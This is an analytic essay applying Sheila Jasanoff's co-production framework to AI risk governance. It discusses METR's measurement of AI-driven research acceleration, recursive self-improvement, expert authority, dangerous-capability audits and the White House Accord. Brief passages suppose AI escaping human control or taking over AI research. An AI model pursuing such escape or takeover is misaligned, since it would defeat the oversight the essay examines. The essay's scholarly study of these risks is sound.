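The fact that a group has a vision doesn't show that the risks it warns about are speculative. DAIR has a vision too, and nobody concludes from this that racial bias in AI systems is speculative. American officials imagined nuclear power as a technology that might escape control, and part of a reactor core did melt at Three Mile Island. Bloor's rule that true and false beliefs should be explained alike supports the same conclusion, because if true beliefs also have social causes, finding a social cause can't show that a belief is false.

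Jasanoff's own work takes a more careful position. In *No Funeral Bells*, Jasanoff and Simmet (2017) argue that values enter public facts in several ways, most obviously through the choice of which facts to treat as important. On this view, it makes sense to ask why one government sets up an institute to study catastrophic AI while another worries about welfare algorithms. The answer might show that a government has its priorities wrong, but it would not show that either danger is unreal.

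The source of a claim matters when nobody can check it. A chief executive who says that his product will transform civilization has obvious reasons to say so, and Barkett's reading is a good argument for caution. People who fear catastrophe reply, with good reason, that a claim's origin doesn't show whether it is true, so the claim should be checked. Some of the steps in their case can be tested by measurement. One is that AI will speed up AI research, so that its abilities grow faster than people can learn to control them. The statistician I. J. Good suggested this in the 1960s, and for decades people could only argue about it.

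For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff from METR, an outside evaluator of AI systems, spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

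METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI's own contribution to the research accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and it found no clear bottleneck that would stop the trend within a year. But other reasonable ways of calculating the figure gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered it to 1.4. Most of the tests also had clear right answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

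*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows how someone who expects catastrophe uses this evidence. RSI means recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with less and less human help. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, and he thinks such a rapid change would probably kill everyone. METR's figures support the first claim much better than the second. They are evidence that AI is already accelerating AI research at one leading company, but they provide little evidence about what goals a far more capable system would have or whether people could control it.

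Even so, this partly answers an objection that Oldenburg and Papyshev raise against their own proposal. A government that waits for observed harm may learn about a catastrophe too late. They reply that officials can treat frightening scenarios as hypotheses to test, and that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, though they leave open whether this will continue. Measuring the speed of research is one such test that can be done without waiting for a disaster.

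Outside reviews have only partly supported Anthropic's claims. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report on these risks did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

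An analyst using co-production would still ask about the evidence, especially who gets to see it. Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was able to publish its main conclusions and say where they rested on redacted material. But it also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one without seeing it.

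The public is much like Boyle's distant readers, who had to trust the gentlemen who witnessed his experiments. METR took no payment from Anthropic, which counts in its favour, though it did accept free use of the company's models for the work. But another experimenter with enough money could build an air pump, while nobody outside Anthropic can repeat this study without the company's permission. This makes the estimate of 1.9 more tentative but doesn't suggest that it is wrong. Outsiders will be able to check it partially by testing future public models.

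An analyst using co-production would also ask why Anthropic made the redactions. Anthropic assumes that it is in a race and that anything it reveals about working faster will help its competitors do the same. If that is right, publishing the evidence could increase the danger that makes people want to see it. But the public has to take this judgement largely on trust too, because Anthropic removed the material that would help to test it.

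## AI expertise and AI rules seen through co-production

Jasanoff has discussed AI mostly in interviews and short essays. In *Is AI friend or foe?*, a Harvard podcast from April 2024, she said that after decades of studying risk she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". People talked about extinction without saying how it would happen, such as whether AI systems would take control of nuclear arsenals or people would gradually stop thinking for themselves. The promises made for AI were much more specific, and this "imbalance in the imagination" troubled her.

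That was a fair comment on much of the public debate, but less fair to the people who worry most. MIRI, for example, does describe a route, through AI that takes over AI research, and METR has since measured an early step along it. Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer scientist on the same podcast, compared AI to the steam engine. Everybody could see that early engines sometimes blew up, but few people could have foreseen that industry would one day damage the ozone layer. He recommended watching closely. Jasanoff agreed, but said that "brakes are not as exciting as accelerators" and asked who would do the watching, since societies seldom pay for it.

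Jasanoff had made a similar point in 2023, in a collection of short essays by Goel, Saghafian and colleagues at the Kennedy School. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with dangerous technologies, had just called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Jasanoff thought both supporters and critics should have been arguing about what people would do during the pause. She drew a warning from 1974, when molecular biologists voluntarily stopped some genetic engineering experiments. In her view, that pause, which many people remember as a success, also let scientists claim that they alone should regulate their research, and they understood the risks too narrowly. When genetically modified crops arrived, people also cared about what they were prepared to eat and what kind of farming seemed natural.

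Jasanoff doesn't think the public needs a say in everything. When Farrar (2026), in *What Makes a Fact, According to a Harvard Social Scientist*, asked her whom people should trust, she said that a small community of physicists might be enough to settle whether a new subatomic particle exists. With infectious diseases, people may want more involvement and more openness. She suggested seven questions for finding the right balance:

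1. Who decided what to ask the experts?
2. Who says that they are an expert?
3. What gives them their authority?
4. What evidence do they use?
5. Who can oversee or criticise them?
6. Where can people put opposing views?
7. How do the participants settle disagreements?

The seven questions are a useful checklist, but two people could agree on all the answers and still disagree about how much public involvement those answers call for.

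### Technologies of humility

*Technologies of Humility* (Jasanoff, 2003) gives a fuller version of this advice. Governments reassure the public with what Jasanoff calls "technologies of hubris", such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which make an uncertain situation look manageable. She wants to add to these methods, not abolish them, but she thinks they have serious faults. They concentrate on known dangers and neglect unknown ones. Their technical language shuts out people who cannot put an objection in the same terms. They also cope badly with evidence that their starting assumptions were wrong. Toxicologists, for example, kept refining their tests of single chemicals, although people are usually exposed to many at once.

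Technologies of humility are methods of decision that start from the limits of prediction and expert control. Jasanoff organises them around four concerns:

- Framing is how people define a problem. Someone who believes that violence is genetic may never look for social causes that a government could do something about.
- Vulnerability concerns who might get hurt, and why. Analysts usually group people by physical traits, and so overlook the history, places and social ties that help some of them to cope.
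- Distribution concerns who gains and who loses. In the late 1990s activists campaigned against a technique for making crops produce sterile seed, which would have stopped poor farmers from replanting what they had harvested. Monsanto, the company they targeted, backed down.
- Learning is difficult because people can agree that something failed and still disagree about the cause. After gas from a US-designed factory killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, the chemical industry improved its accounting and its communication about risk. It developed no new way to judge the danger of moving a technology to a country with very different industrial habits.

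In her 2003 article, Jasanoff complained that well-defined dangers get more attention than indeterminate ones. In 2024 she complained that the danger from AI was not well defined. The two complaints are compatible only if vagueness is a reason to investigate a danger rather than dismiss it. This seems to be her view, since she went on to ask who would do the monitoring.

None of this advice follows from co-production alone. A dictator could accept that knowledge and social order form together and conclude that he should control both. To get from co-production to technologies of humility, Jasanoff needs the moral premise that people who will live with a decision should have a say in it, and the factual premise that their involvement will improve the decision.

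The factual premise is the less secure of the two. Jasanoff reports that openness often inflames a controversy. In 1998 Senator Richard Shelby added a clause to a spending bill that gave the public access to data from publicly funded research. He wanted the data behind a Harvard study of air pollution, which the government had used to justify a strict new limit. The law gave opponents a way to attack the science for political reasons. Publishing everything Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might likewise have started more arguments than it ended. Jasanoff thinks discussing the four concerns would make participation more productive, but she calls them "pebbles thrown into a pond, with untested force".

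### Who counts as an expert?

A year before that article, Collins and Evans (2002) asked in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* where public participation should stop. Both are sociologists who accept most of their field's findings about the social side of science. In their account, scientists of the 1950s and 1960s could speak with authority on almost anything. Later research showed that other people also had relevant knowledge, which solved what Collins and Evans call the Problem of Legitimacy. But it left open how far the right to take part in technical decisions should spread, which they call the Problem of Extension.

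Collins and Evans propose separating expertise from political rights. On their view, anyone with relevant specialist experience is an expert, with or without a degree. After the Chernobyl disaster, for example, sheep farmers in Cumbria knew things about hill grazing that government scientists had overlooked. A physicist has no special authority on sheep and should count as an ordinary citizen on that subject. Citizens keep their right to influence decisions, but that right doesn't make them experts.

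Collins and Evans acknowledge that politics influences science. In nineteenth-century Edinburgh, for example, local politics influenced what researchers reported seeing in the human brain. But they argue that it would still have been wrong for the researchers to consult the city's politicians about the brain's structure. They also point out that politicians usually have to act before scientists agree and so must choose their experts without hindsight, which applies well to AI.

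Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, answered that deciding which questions are technical is already a political act. Her work on regulation explains why. Committees that advise on air pollution have to define a "maximally exposed person", which means deciding whether this imaginary person spends a lifetime beside the factory fence or goes out to work each day. Chemistry can't settle that, but the definition enters the regulations as a technical term.

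A danger threshold for an AI model raises the same difficulty. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that gives novices serious help with making a biological weapon, and tests a model with a harmless substitute task. Thirty of the 100 novices who use the model succeed, compared with 20 of the 100 who have only a search engine. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Collins and Evans would leave that calculation and the design of the task to people who know statistics and laboratory work, including experienced technicians without degrees. They would let the public and its representatives decide how much extra risk to accept.

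Jasanoff argues that these jobs are hard to keep apart. By convention, researchers don't announce an effect unless chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. The company could therefore report that it had found no significant effect and release the model. But that convention exists to stop scientists from announcing discoveries too early. Someone who fears an epidemic could reasonably ask the company to rule out a large effect before release, which this trial doesn't do. That person and the company could accept the same statistics and still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. The company also decided to test novices rather than trained biologists, who might get much more out of the model.

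Collins and Evans have the better argument once people have agreed on the question, because a public vote on how to run a laboratory trial would be a poor way to find out what a model can do. But Jasanoff's is better on who chooses the question and sets the burden of proof.

The two sides may also be closer than they were. Jasanoff's example of the subatomic particle resembles Collins and Evans's view that a small core of specialists should judge claims about gravitational waves. Both sides also worry about political interference. Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) wrote that they and their latest critics all wanted to protect expertise from the new US government, and Jasanoff told Farrar that the worry today is about explicit political agendas driving science.

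### Two studies of AI governance in practice

In *It is currently hodgepodge*, Varanasi and Goyal (2023) applied Jasanoff's idiom to AI companies. Between April and June 2022, they interviewed 23 people, including engineers, designers, managers and policy advisers, from 10 organisations for about an hour each. All but one worked for an American organisation. ChatGPT came out that November, so the study describes an earlier period.

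The interviewees worked on "responsible AI", which covered commitments such as fairness, privacy and transparency. In some companies, individual employees had taken on this work themselves. One programme manager called them "responsible innovation vigilantes". They did it on top of their normal jobs, often without recognition, and two people said the strain had led them to stop. In other companies, managers chose the values. This gave the work more support but left less room for thought, and one engineer said the ethical questions had been cleared before a project arrived. Some companies had central advisory teams, but employees didn't always know whom to contact or when.

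People coped by holding office hours, inventing scenarios to discuss, and writing model cards, which are short documents that describe a model and its limits. Varanasi and Goyal count ten such methods.

They sort their findings under three of Jasanoff's four ordering instruments (institutions, discourses and representations) and leave out identities. This omission is strange because the vigilantes are their most memorable finding. One technical manager had become "the face of privacy" for a team. They could have used identities to examine why some of these people became recognised experts while others remained volunteers.

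Varanasi and Goyal also write about what "fruitful co-production" requires, using the word in a sense closer to the participatory one than to Jasanoff's. A recruitment agency found their interviewees by looking for people already active in responsible AI, so the interviews can't show how common these problems were across the industry.

The US AI Safety Institute Consortium looks like another good case for the idiom. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement agency, created it to bring outside organisations into its work on AI safety. Oduro, Marwick, Johnson and Meyer (2025) use it as one of two case studies in *Troubling translation*, alongside the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative. They argue that researchers, who are often urged to "translate" their findings for policymakers, have to build relationships with officials as well as simplify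 their language.

Their abstract presents the problem as one of translation and mentions neither Jasanoff nor co-production. The subject still overlaps with hers, since she also asks how knowledge made in one place becomes usable in another. An analyst using her idiom would also ask whether the needs of officials changed what the researchers studied.

### The White House Accord as an illustration

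On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December the signatories agreed on the first deadlines. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews.

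An ordinary political account, without co-production, explains a good deal of this, including why both sides would like a voluntary deal. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies keep control of their own safety work, and the president can announce a safety agreement without slowing the industry down.

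Jasanoff's four ordering instruments can be applied to the same events, though this is an illustration, not a published finding. The outside auditors are an identity, the company safety teams are an institution, the new official name for AI is a discourse, and the control standards and audit reports are representations.

This reading adds most when applied to the auditors. AI safety auditors do not yet have a profession comparable to that of financial auditors, which is old and has examinations, licences and agreed standards. Under the December timetable, companies will hire AI safety auditors before the control standards are due. The first auditors may therefore help to decide what an AI audit is, and the first audits will influence who can later claim to be an AI auditor. Co-production draws attention to the risk that whatever these auditors happen to be good at checking becomes the standard.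 This could happen even with strict and honest auditors, whereas a political account would focus on those who go easy on their clients.

The standards and reports also frame the danger of AI as something that a well-run company can contain. They use internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, which come from corporate accounting, where they serve to catch fraud and bad management. A company could follow all its procedures, receive a clean report and still release a dangerous model if nobody knew how to test for the danger. Directors and officials who read the report would get most of their knowledge of the model from it.

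The framing also affects who has a voice. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions that Trump supports building data centres quickly despite the concerns of nearby communities, and that he promised them the companies would make a positive contribution. A good local reporter would notice, without using Jasanoff's idiom, that the people living there may care more about the data centre than about the company's internal controls.

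Calling the safety teams an institution adds only vocabulary. Several of the companies had people working on safety long before the Accord. The important question is whether the new teams can delay a release, which is a form of the question political scientists have always asked about who holds a veto.

The renaming is harder to judge. Trump has told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually reserve the term for AI far more capable than people, but the Accord uses it for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The term is already in the name of a new institution, the "Super Intelligence Force", headed by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force*.

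There is little sign so far that the new name has made the danger MIRI describes harder to discuss. In principle it could, because officials now use the same word for a system that might escape human control and for a program that sorts email. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. For now, the "discourse" is mostly branding, though it would become more than that if agencies began to award money or write rules according to the new name.

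### Abilities and audits

A model's abilities do not depend on who audits it, so a critic could object that all of this is about paperwork. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, it can do so whether the auditor is a virologist, an accountant or nobody. Co-production is compatible with this. Wattenberg made a related point to Jasanoff in the Harvard podcast. He accepted that the people who build AI influence what it becomes, but added that some things had simply turned out to be much easier than people expected, and others harder.

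The auditor affects what everyone else believes about the model. Two auditors can get different results from the same model if one gives it more time, better tools or clearer instructions. A low score may mean that the model can't do a task, or that the auditor didn't know how to get it to. Collins and Evans distinguish people who can do specialist work from people who understand it well enough to discuss it with specialists. An auditor who can only discuss the work could check that a company had followed its own rules, but might easily miss an ability that the company hadn't thought to look for.

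Audits can also change later models. If auditors test for help with pathogens but not for help with fraud, a company has a reason to train its next model to refuse questions about pathogens and less reason to do anything about fraud. The next model's behavior will then depend partly on which tests the auditors chose. So the objection is right about a finished model being audited, but not about the models a company builds afterwards. The size of this effect is unknown. Once the Accord's audits have run for a year or two, researchers could begin to estimate it by comparing how the six companies' models change in the areas that auditors test and in those they don't.
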